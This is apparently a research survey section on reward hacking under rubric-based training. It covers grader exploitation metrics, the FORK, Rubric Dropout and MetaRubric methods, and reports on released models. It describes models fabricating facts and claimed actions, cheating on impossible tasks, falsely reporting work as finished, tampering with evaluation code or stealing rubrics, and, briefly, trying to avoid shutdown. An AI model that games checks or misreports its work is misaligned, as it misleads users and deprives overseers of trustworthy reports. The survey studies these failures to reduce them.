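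These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the 87% is not an estimate for the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues report this lack of safety training only for the o3 versions, not for the two open models they also tested, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. On coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a copy that learned to cheat on tests when Redwood Research, a safety organisation, trained it. For Kimi K2.5, the corresponding figures were 2 and 15. The evidence for growth during training comes from a single o3 run, mostly on short programming tasks. The fine-tuning may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not check.

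A reward-seeking model should write honest confessions if it believes that the confession grader rewards honesty. The same model could invent the footbridge's designer because it believes that the answer grader rewards including all four items. Højmark and colleagues did not test a model with confession training. Such a test could give one copy of the model documents saying that the confession grader rewards claims of full compliance, and check whether that copy still admits that it guessed the designer.

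## Checklist scores that reward completeness, 2026

Developers score a confession separately from the answer it describes, so they still need a way to score the answer. Many requests have several parts or no single right answer, so an answer key doesn't fit them. For these, developers increasingly use *rubrics*, which are checklists of weighted criteria, each written for one prompt. A language model grades an answer by deciding which criteria it meets. Most criteria are met by including something in the answer, so training on rubrics is the most direct test so far of what happens when a score rewards completeness.

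### How a rubric becomes a reward

The grader marks each criterion $k$ as met ($g_k = 1$) or not met ($g_k = 0$). If $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

GRPO then compares this reward with the average of the group, as it does with an answer key.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a rubric for a simple medical question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. A good answer needs one sentence, but the rubric has 16 criteria. Several require the age range in different forms. Others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two technical names for the injury, each used at least twice. Two criteria require the answer to be brief and stay on the subject,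 but a model can earn most of the points by ignoring them.

The rubric comes from RubricHub, a large public dataset generated by language models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 12,956 RubricHub criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that require the absence of something, such as errors or fabricated details, carried 8.6%. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this imbalance is hard to avoid, because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should include but not all the ways it might mislead.

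Suppose a rubric for the footbridge gives 3 points each for naming the river, the opening year, the designer and the number of spans, and 1 point for containing no fabricated facts. The last criterion has about 8% of the weight, close to the share in RubricHub. The sparse honest answer earns 7 of 13 points, or 0.54. An answer that invents the designer and the spans earns 12 points, or 0.92, even if the grader recognises both inventions.

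Many rubrics are stricter than this. About half the weight in RubricHub is on criteria that state the fact itself, so a criterion might require the answer to name a particular engineer. A wrong name and an omission then both earn nothing, so a wrong guess doesn't lower the score. If each of the two guesses has a one-in-four chance of being right and the grader makes no mistakes, the guessing answer averages 0.58, still slightly more than the honest one.

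Adding the points together also lets a response miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this as a form of reward hacking. One alternative is to group criteria so that an answer must meet all of them to get any credit.

### Graders that give credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues tested two ways that training on rubrics can go wrong. The grader can credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or it can apply the rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer.

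Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they used a weak grader and a strong grader with the same training settings. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap enough to be a common choice, and the strong grader was GPT-OSS-120B. They checked the graders' verdicts against a panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that had no part in the training. On answers from the model before this training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92% of both.

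Average agreement can hide the errors that training exploits. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked at what the policy had just learned. Every 25 training steps, they found the criteria that the training grader now credited but had not credited at the previous check, and asked how many of these new credits the panel rejected. The *exploitation rate* is

$$\frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}.$$

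For example, if the grader newly credits criteria worth 20 points and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 9 of those points, the rate is 45%. The measure is conservative because it doesn't count criteria that only two panel members reject.

| Training run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak grader | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak grader | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong grader | 15–21%, no upward trend |
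| Science, strong grader | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak grader, most of the policy's apparent gains between checks were false credit. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed almost the same rise in medicine, about 25 points, so the problem was not limited to the smallest model.

The exploitation rate can rise without the policy getting worse, because once the policy has made the real improvements available to it, more of its new credits will be mistakes. But the panel's own score also stopped improving. In the medical run with the weak grader, it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450, while the training score kept climbing. HealthBench scores, which came from a different grader, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. In the run with the strong grader, they reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

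Some of the panel's rejections, which covered 15% to 28% of new credits, may have been errors, because its members did not fully agree with experts. On a separate set of answers, they scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a measure of agreement with medical and science experts, where 100 is perfect. The strong grader scored about 80, roughly the same as the panel's members, and the weak grader scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

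Mahmoud and colleagues had other language models sort all 53,447 false credits by the reason for the mistake. The mistakes fell into three main types, each illustrated here with an invented footbridge criterion.

- *Partial compound* (36.0%). The criterion asks for several things and the grader accepts some of them. It asks for the designer and the reason for the design, and the answer gives only a name.
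- *Implicit as explicit* (34.6%). The grader infers something that the answer never states. The criterion asks the answer to say that the bridge is a replacement for an older one, and the answer only mentions that people have crossed there for centuries.
- *Imprecise verification* (29.4%). The grader accepts something related but different. The criterion asks for the designer, and the answer names the builder.

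The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same and barely changed during training. A better grader therefore reduces the problem without removing any one type of mistake.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a model trained on rubric scores increasingly wrote that its responses satisfied the rubric, even when the derivation or explanation the user had requested was missing. This misleads the grader more clearly than leaving out a detail does, because the claim is false and the answer itself shows that it is. To detect these false claims, the researchers searched for responses that claimed to be correct or to meet the rubric, then had another model regrade them and quote supporting text for each criterion.

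In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) build known biases into the judge to make such failures easier to study. They can then see when a policy starts to exploit a particular bias, which is difficult when several unknown biases act together.

### Knowing when to stop

A developer who can't afford to run a panel needs another way to notice that training has stopped helping. Mahmoud and colleagues propose one that uses only the policy. They sample answers from the policy while it can see the rubric, then measure how likely it is to write the same answers without the rubric. The *self-internalization gap* is the average per-token difference between the answers' log-probabilities with and without the rubric. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the kind of answer that meets the rubric.

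In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training grader's score was highest at or near the end of every run, so a developer relying on it would have had no reason to stop the runs with the weak grader early.

The same measurements show how much a rubric score depends on knowing the criteria. The panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when its prompt included the medical criteria. After training with the weak grader, without seeing the criteria, the model never scored above 0.38. Seeing the criteria gave the model an unfair advantage in this comparison, because many of them contain the fact it needs to state.

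### Correct grading of an incomplete rubric

The second failure can occur even when the grader makes no mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers with those of the medical model trained with the strong grader. When the three panel models judged with the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without it, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%.

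The judges without the rubric also scored both models from 1 to 7 on separate qualities.

| Quality | Original model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. On the correctness scale, a 5 means one or two incorrect claims and a 3 means three or four, so the typical answer went from one or two errors to between two and three. Scores fell further with the weak grader, by more than 2 points overall in medicine. In science, the overall score fell by only 0.31 with the strong grader, but the judges preferred the trained model's answers only 37.6% of the time.

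The model's results by type of criterion fit this pattern. The weighted share of presence criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Performance improved most, by 35 points, on criteria for safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer. Performance on criteria that forbid something, such as fabricating eligibility rules, fell by 6 points.

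Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and the number of incorrect claims rose with the number of claims. For a given prompt, answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed (a correlation of −0.008). These results suggest that the model made more claims, each about as likely to be wrong as before, and are only weak evidence that training made it more willing to invent things. A reader who trusts every sentence would still end up with more false beliefs.

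These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether rewriting the rubrics would prevent the decline. The judges were told to pay special attention to correctness and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one, which may also have affected the size of their preference for the original model. The decline was smaller on HealthBench questions, from 4.64 to 4.41 overall, even though the instructions were the same.

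### Scoring every sentence

In information-retrieval terms, a rubric measures *recall* (the share of the wanted material that an answer includes) but not *precision* (the share of the answer that is worth having). *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward called FORK that combines the two.

1. A language model divides the answer into units of about one sentence each and drops greetings, headings and other text without content.
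2. The grader matches each criterion that the answer meets to the sentences responsible. Every such criterion has one point of credit, which those sentences share equally. If two sentences both name the river, each gets half a point for it.
3. The grader sets a threshold for the answer, and a sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches that threshold.
4. The grader separately decides whether each sentence is factually correct.
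5. Precision, $P$, is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. Recall, $C$, is the ordinary rubric score.

The reward is the weighted harmonic mean

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2 P + C}.$$

At $\beta = 1$ precision and recall count equally, and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to recall. Unlike an ordinary average, the harmonic mean stays low if either part is low, so covering everything doesn't make up for a page of padding. When Ryu and colleagues used an ordinary average instead, recall fell from 32.5% to 26.2% because the policy gained enough from precision to score well with less coverage.

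Suppose the footbridge rubric has four equally weighted criteria, which require only that the answer name a river, a year, a designer and a number of spans. The model gives the correct river and year but makes up the designer and the number of spans, and the grader recognises that both are false.

| Answer | Sentences | Recall | Precision | FORK, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four items and four sentences of padding | 8 | 1 | 2/8 | 0.40 |
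| All four items, one sentence each | 4 | 1 | 2/4 | 0.67 |
| River and year, and a sentence admitting the gaps | 3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.57 |
| River and year, with no mention of the gaps | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 |

Under the ordinary rubric score, the first two answers would both get 1 and the last two 0.5. FORK ranks the padded answer last, but it still ranks a short answer with two inventions above the sparse honest answer. Admitting the gaps even lowers the score, because the admission doesn't help meet any criterion and so counts as an unnecessary sentence. The model would score higher if it left out the missing information without saying so.

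Criteria that state the correct designer and number of spans would help. The four-sentence answer with two wrong guesses would then score 0.50, below the 0.57 for the honest answer that admits the gaps. But if each guess had a one-in-four chance of being right, guessing would still score higher on average, at 0.63.

Ryu and colleagues did not test questions like this, where the model should admit a gap. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on RubricHub and had GPT-5.4, without the rubric, compare the trained model's answers with the original's. The table gives the medical results, with recall, precision and length measured on RubricHub's test questions.

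| Reward | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Preferred to original, RubricHub (%) | Preferred to original, HealthBench (%) | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | – | 2,432 |
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 9,195 |
| Rubric plus two general criteria | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 18.5 | 8,457 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6 | 22.1 | 8,736 |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 71.6 | 3,584 |
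| FORK, $\beta = 1$ | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 74.1 | 3,533 |

According to the abstract, FORK raised the win rate from 10.6% to 68.0%, and from 22.1% to 74.1% on HealthBench, compared with the original rubric reward. But in the results table, the lower figures belong to OnlineRubrics, a method that adds new criteria during training. The original rubric had win rates of only 3.1% and 7.1%. FORK's answers were less than half as long as the original rubric's. With $\beta = 1.25$, FORK matched the original rubric's recall of 35.8% and had a precision of 49.0%.

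Adding criteria that require every part to be necessary and every claim to be correct barely helped. One likely reason is that the model loses the same number of points for one false claim as for ten, whereas FORK lowers the reward further with each bad sentence.

Ryu and colleagues give two examples of what happens without such a penalty. The model trained on the ordinary rubric answered a question about a cough that might come from an allergy, signed off, and then started again with more detail, several times. When asked for the work done by a force on a particle moving round a circle, it correctly calculated $2\pi$. It then added a verification step that wrongly called the force conservative, which would make the work zero, and explained away the contradiction. The model trained with FORK stopped after the correct calculation.

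FORK did not make the original model more accurate. On the 1-to-7 scale, factual correctness was 4.90 for the original model, 3.77 after training on the ordinary rubric and 4.81 with FORK. The judge preferred FORK's answers to the original ones mainly because they scored higher for completeness and safety.

The win rates also depend heavily on the judge's instructions. A variant of FORK that drew its precision criteria from comparing two answers to each prompt before training won only 20.7% of comparisons under the main instructions, which Mahmoud and colleagues also used, but 88.6% under a second set. FORK itself did well under both, with 84.8% under the second set at $\beta = 1$. Ryu and colleagues did not report results for the ordinary rubric under the second set, so its 3.1% may partly reflect instructions that penalise long answers. Rewarding the policy for a judge's overall preference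 achieved about the same win rate as FORK but covered less of the rubric.

The correctness check is the weakest part in the footbridge example. The training grader judges whether each sentence is true, which requires correct information about who designed the bridge. If it accepts the invented names, the four-sentence answer gets a perfect score. Ryu and colleagues chose the best of five candidate graders by comparing their verdicts on 40 answers with those of three leading models. The chosen grader's correlation with those models was 0.70 for correctness and 0.53 for necessity.

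### Changing which criteria count

Yang and colleagues try to make the rubric harder to exploit without adding new checks. If the same criterion counts towards the reward at every step, a policy has time to learn an easy way to satisfy it, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary to look well organised. *Rubric Dropout* randomly removes 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step. All the answers to one prompt lose the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. The method needs no extra calls to the grader.

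The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and tested them on questions and rubrics from other sources. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much to run, also scored the answers. Without dropout, the results followed the familiar over-optimisation curve. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on science peaked at 67.5% by Claude's score and fell by more than 21 points within 600 steps, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. By late in training, all of that model's answers reached the length limit, and most of the text was headings and placeholder lists.

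Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. With half the criteria dropped, the score peaked at about the same level and later fell 16 points. Averaged over the last third of training, Claude's score was 57.4% with dropout and 50.4% without. In medicine, it was 30.1% with dropout and 28.2% without.

The medical result is less certain because most configurations had only one training run. Yang and colleagues repeated the independent dropout run only for the 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other. The same model scored 23.2% without dropout, so one run suggests a gain of 3 points and the other suggests none. The 7-point gain in science is larger than this variation.

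Some rubrics reward the same behaviour several times, as the one for nursemaid's elbow does. If three criteria reward the same behaviour and each has a 50% chance of removal, the chance of removing all three is only 12.5%. *Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group together, which raises that chance to 50%. It scored higher than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the largest gain comes from the less favourable of the two runs just mentioned, and comparing the earlier run of each kind reverses the result.

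Dropout can't add a penalty that the rubric lacks. Yang and colleagues show that, apart from the effect of GRPO's rescaling, dropout on average changes the size of an answer's advantage but not its direction. If a criterion rewards the footbridge answer for naming any designer, an invented name still earns credit on every step that keeps the criterion and loses nothing on the other steps. Yang and colleagues measured quality with a stronger judge that used a rubric, so they did not test the second failure, in which even correct grading favours the worse answer.

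### Requiring evidence for each point

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, address the grader's mistakes more directly. They define *vacuous credit* as credit a grader gives for a criterion when the answer omits the information or action that the criterion requires. In one case, a patient asked how often to have check-ups after getting a stent and whether the schedule varied by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model said only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader still gave it credit.

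Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete exactly the content that earned it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When the edit removed only generic statements, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. Deleting the required content therefore lowered the rate by only 11 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 25 for GPT-5.4-mini.

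MetaRubric asks the grader for three scores between 0 and 1 on each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three,

$$\rho = \min(u^{\text{sat}}, u^{\text{cov}}, u^{\text{sup}}).$$

Another rule caps an answer's total reward at its score for how well its claims are supported. Between training stages, the method also rewrites vague criteria and gives more weight to criteria the policy often fails.

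This method comes closer than the others to measuring whether the model had grounds for a claim. Suppose the footbridge request comes with a document that gives only the river and the year. An invented designer scores 1 for content but 0 for support, so it adds nothing to the total. With four equal criteria, the complete-looking answer and the sparse honest one both score 0.5 before adjustments for style. Inventing the two missing items no longer raises the score, and would lower it if the grader rated the support for the whole answer below 0.5.

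Another part of the reward discourages the honest answer. A small reader model answers multiple-choice questions using only the policy's response, and the policy gets a higher reward when the reader answers correctly. This encourages the policy to state specific facts, and admitting that a fact is missing would usually not help the reader answer.

MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric in every comparison. On PubMedQA, where the model answers yes, no or maybe from a medical abstract, accuracy rose by 6 to 20 points. This is useful evidence because the score doesn't depend on a judge. But MetaRubric's gain over the best other training method for each model was at most 1.8 points, and Fan and Yoon ran each configuration only once.

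The evidence checks also account for only part of the gain. Removing them lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy score on HealthBench's hardest questions from 13.0 to 11.8, while freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it to 9.8. Training a new model on the final rubric gave 9.0, barely above the untrained model's 8.8. The benefit seems to depend on changing the rubric as the model changes during training, so a developer can't get the same gain by reusing the finished rubric.

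No published test compares FORK, Rubric Dropout and MetaRubric in the same set-up. They could in principle work together, because Rubric Dropout changes which criteria count, MetaRubric checks whether the answer really meets each one, and FORK penalises sentences that help meet none of them.

### Criteria for what is missing

These experiments all measure correctness or support, not honesty in the sense used earlier. None used neutral questions to test what the trained models believed, so an incorrect claim might be an error, a guess or a knowing falsehood. The trained models were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and language models made nearly all the judgments.

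*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) comes closer to testing honesty. It uses tasks that the available evidence can't settle, so an honest answer has to say so. It then checks whether a rubric generated by a language model scores a dishonest answer higher than an honest one. In one case, the dishonest answer treated missing evidence as proof that a probability was zero, and the rubric scored it above the answer that kept to the evidence. Even if a grader applied this rubric perfectly, training on the scores would teach a model to overclaim.

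*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes a way to fix the rubric before training, which could be combined with methods that act during training. In the footbridge example, a rubric author with the source document could replace "names the designer" with "says that the document does not name the designer". The admission would then earn points in an ordinary rubric, and FORK would count it as necessary.

That works when the gap is in a document the author can read. When a model answers from memory, the gap is in the model's knowledge, which differs between models and changes during training. An author who knows the designer's name will put it in the rubric, and a model without that knowledge will get no credit for answering "I don't know."

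## Evidence from released models, 2025 to 2026

The rubric experiments used small models trained for the purpose. A commercial model goes through many kinds of training, mostly under rewards that its developer keeps private, so outsiders can rarely trace a habit to the reward that produced it. But they can give a released model a task it cannot do and see whether it admits that.

### Invented actions

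OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, in April 2025. That month Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported that a pre-release version of o3 falsely claimed to have taken actions to work out its answers. In one conversation, it claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT, which it could not do.

Unlike the made-up facts in the footbridge answer, o3's inventions were about the work it had done to get its answers. A user can recompute a number but usually can't tell whether the model ran a program to get it. Grading against an answer key doesn't discourage these inventions either, because only the final result is scored. Transluce's researchers suspected that OpenAI's reinforcement learning for these models amplified problems that standard training methods usually reduce. They also pointed out that the model's written reasoning is removed from the conversation after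 each answer. If the user then asks how o3 got a number, the model can't check what it did, and the honest reply would be that it doesn't know.

Some invented actions are hard to explain as attempts to earn a reward. In another conversation, o3 claimed to have spent a weekend reading documents it had read in 36 seconds. Few users would be more satisfied because the reading took longer. A person given the same task could truthfully say it took a weekend, so o3 may have been imitating the way people write. If so, the first stage of training produced the claim and later training failed to remove it. The laptop story could have the same origin.

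OpenAI's own tests also showed more false answers. On PersonQA, the company's set of questions about people, o3 hallucinated on 33% of questions and o4-mini on 48%, compared with 16% for the earlier o1 and 14.8% for o3-mini. OpenAI attributed o3's result to its making more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate. Mahmoud and colleagues later saw the same pattern in models trained on rubrics.

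### Rewarding a model for admitting failure

OpenAI tried to train this behaviour out of GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. According to the system card (the safety report published with a model), the company gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting it couldn't do them. OpenAI also disabled tools such as web browsing, or made them return errors, so that the model would learn to report the fault instead of inventing a result. In one test, OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts. The earlier model o3 had usually answered as though it could see the chart, while GPT-5 did so about one time in ten.

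That is a large improvement on a problem similar to the footbridge one, though OpenAI measured it on much the same kind of gap it had trained on. A developer who deletes a chart or breaks a tool knows exactly what is missing and can reward the model for mentioning it. The gap is also visible in the prompt. Neither is true of a fact the model never learned, such as who designed the footbridge.

Developers have also balanced answering and declining differently. In August 2025 OpenAI published tests of Anthropic's Claude models on questions that provoke hallucination, without tools such as browsing. Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused fewer and hallucinated more. OpenAI was testing a competitor, but this result did not favor its own models. It took the refusals as a sign that Claude models are aware of their uncertainty. However, the answers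 Claude models did give still had low accuracy, which suggests that they could not tell precisely which answers they knew.

### What the 2026 system cards add

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, describes it as the company's best-aligned model so far on nearly every measure. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, cites a less favourable figure from that card. When Anthropic gave the model impossible tasks and clearly told it not to cheat, it still cheated about 20% of the time, much like earlier models. The honest response, which OpenAI had rewarded in GPT-5, is to report that the task can't be done.

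Good results on a developer's own tests can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to explain which tests it had built after training. It added that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The results are best read alongside the remaining failures, the model's awareness of being tested and the limits of OpenAI's monitoring.

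The revision also covered what OpenAI calls verbalized metagaming, where a model reasons in writing about how someone will grade it. A model that recognises a test of honesty could admit there that it doesn't know something, but make up an answer when a customer asks the same question. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI counts as better alignment could be a warning sign.

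### Looking successful on work that is hard to check

Greenblatt's essay draws mainly on his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on large projects where the models worked for long periods without supervision. He reports that they oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. He calls this *apparent-success-seeking*, meaning that the model seeks to appear to have done well, possibly sacrificing other goals to do so. He thinks the models have a jumble of learned drives and rules of thumb, backed by motivated reasoning, rather than a coherent plan. He attributes the behavior mainly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in reinforcement learning.

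In one of Greenblatt's examples, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert some code to a different way of running tasks, so that a user could interrupt it at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests passed because the code they covered hadn't changed. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it replied that it hadn't.

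He saw the same pattern in other work. One model ran a script to set up some new machines and reported that the task was done, despite error messages showing that the setup had failed. Another model built a set of multi-step questions that accidentally gave away an intermediate answer. When asked to show some examples, it presented them neatly without mentioning the fault, but it identified the fault immediately when asked whether there were any issues.

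In both cases the model had the missing information or could easily find it, so the fault is closer to omission than to the ungrounded guess of a model that has never learned who designed the footbridge. A year earlier, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on long tasks, had described a related pattern in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Models exploited bugs in METR's scoring code, yet when METR asked them about such strategies, their answers disavowed the strategies and showed an understanding of what users wanted.

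Greenblatt tried to force the models to finish their tasks. He wrote a checklist, used software to keep the model from stopping, and told the model to print a statement that it had thoroughly completed the task and the checklist. The model sometimes printed the statement when it wasn't true. He calls that clearly a lie, though elsewhere in the essay he says he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. Both claims can be right if the statement is plainly false but the intention behind it is uncertain.

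He also says he almost never sees unprompted warnings from a model that it may have done part of a job badly. One would expect this from training against reward models like those Fein and colleagues tested, which scored wrong answers higher when the answers contained no hedge. But Anthropic's rewards are private, so that link is a guess.

A separate copy of the model can review the work, and Greenblatt finds such reviews mostly accurate on simple cases. On harder projects, the reviewer sometimes overestimates what the worker has achieved because of the written account of the work, occasionally even when Greenblatt has told it which kind of cheating to look for. Runs that cheat can also look better while getting less done, so a reviewer who picks the best of several runs may pick one that cheated. Greenblatt thinks he sees more cheating when he selects runs this way. Gao and colleagues measured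 the same risk with best-of-n sampling.

### Length and difficulty of checking

If Greenblatt is right about the cause, the length of a task matters less than whether a grader can tell that part of it is missing. The earlier formula for the value of a guessed item gives the same result, since neither the number of items nor the hours of work appears in it. A piece of work that the model skipped but presented as done has no chance of being right. With a penalty of one point, and a chance $d$ that the grader catches the omission, its value is

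$$1-2d.$$

If a test suite catches 90% of such omissions, a model that skips the work and claims to have done it loses 0.8 points on average. If a reader catches 5%, the model gains 0.9 points on average, while admitting the omission earns nothing. A ten-hour programming job with thorough tests can therefore reward honesty better than a one-line question about a footbridge.

Greenblatt sees these problems least on ordinary programming tasks where he works closely with the model. The parts that models skip tend to be tricky, and it's hard to tell at a glance whether they were completed. On conceptual and writing tasks, where a program can't help with grading, the models often seem to him to barely try, though he suspects this has partly separate causes.

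Longer projects can still make the problem worse. A reviewer with half an hour for a project of forty parts has 45 seconds for each, so $d$ falls as the project grows. Models may also have learned to stop before they fill their context window. Opus 4.5 had a window of about 200,000 tokens and often stopped just before that limit. Opus 4.6 had a window of a million tokens but tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000. Greenblatt guesses that training rewarded finishing early, perhaps through a penalty on length or because the developer's software cut off long attempts and scored them as failures. That would explain why a model stops early, and weak checking would explain why it still claims to have finished.

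His observations can't separate these effects, because his longest tasks also tend to be the hardest to do and to check. An experiment would have to vary length while keeping the checking the same. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes closer to this by giving 13 leading models tasks both separately and in chains, where the length of the chain represents the length of a real project. Each task takes several steps with tools and leaves openings for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that evaluate the work.

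Automated checking is not enough by itself, since the models that METR caught in 2025 had found bugs in the programs that checked their work. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a later METR finding that Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80% of attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode test, using various methods to steal the grading rubric. The incentive to fake a particular result depends on how reliably the checker detects that kind of faking.

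### Objections to Greenblatt's account

Greenblatt admits that his use is unusual. He pushes models close to their limits and leaves agents alone for longer than most customers do. His evidence is therefore a poor guide to how often a typical user meets the problem, but it may still show what training rewards when nobody can easily check the result.

Some of the failures may be due to a lack of ability, and Greenblatt accepts that it is often unclear whether a model overlooked a flaw or hid it. The strongest evidence for concealment is that models give the right answer as soon as he asks. But he also found that models sometimes take a request to look for issues as a hint that there is one, and one model kept asking him where the problem was when there was none. So a model that admits a flaw as soon as it is asked may do so partly because the question made it search for one. The failed setup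 script is harder to explain this way, since the error messages were already in the model's context.

Others told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less but is also less competent on vaguely specified tasks. He suspects that Anthropic trained its models more on hard-to-grade tasks, which made them more useful on those tasks but also worse behaved. That would support his explanation, but it rests on second-hand impressions.

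A developer might not need to change the training if better supervision could catch the faults. Greenblatt's prompts and reviews resolved about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one, but they made the work slower and more bloated, and he had to tailor them to the specific faults.

Companies also have a commercial reason to fix this, because customers dislike unfinished work. He gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he describes would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. He expects similar problems to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what good work looks like.

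Readers' comments on the essay mostly add examples. One describes agents in a public experiment called AI Village that marked hacking challenges as completed without solving them, and used a chess engine in a tournament they were supposed to play themselves. Another reader, asking about a recent attempt to automate alignment research, expects it to contain both a lot of reward hacking and real progress. This comment is a useful reminder that an impressive report can still reflect real work.

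### Whether habits learned on short tasks spread

Badly graded long tasks would be enough to produce what Greenblatt saw. But developers also train models on very large numbers of short tasks. A model might learn from these that looking finished is rewarded, then apply that lesson to other tasks.

In *Reward Hacking Behavior Can Generalize Across Tasks* (2024), Kei Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on several sets of questions whose scoring had a flaw the model could exploit. They used expert iteration, which samples many answers, keeps the highest-scoring ones and trains the model to imitate them. After training, the model also exploited flaws more often in sets of questions it hadn't trained on. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and the researchers chose or built the sets so that exploitation was possible.

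School of Reward Hacks, a 2025 study by Mia Taylor and colleagues, comes closest to the concern about short tasks. The study trained models, including GPT-4.1, on more than a thousand small, harmless requests, such as writing a poem or a simple function, paired with answers that exploit a weakness in the request's stated grading method. The trained models went on to exploit graders in new settings and, when they could choose their grader, preferred less knowledgeable ones. GPT-4.1 also gave harmful responses on unrelated subjects, including attempts to avoid being shut down.

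The models in that study copied hacks that the researchers had written into the data, whereas a model in ordinary training finds its own hacks among many honest successes. The study's requests also described the flawed grading method, but someone asking about a footbridge doesn't explain how the answer will be scored.

*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on hacks that do little harm also used hacks that require serious harm and evading oversight. This is some evidence that training strengthens a general tendency to exploit scores and not only the specific trick. However, the models may have noticed they were in a test, which could have affected their behaviour.

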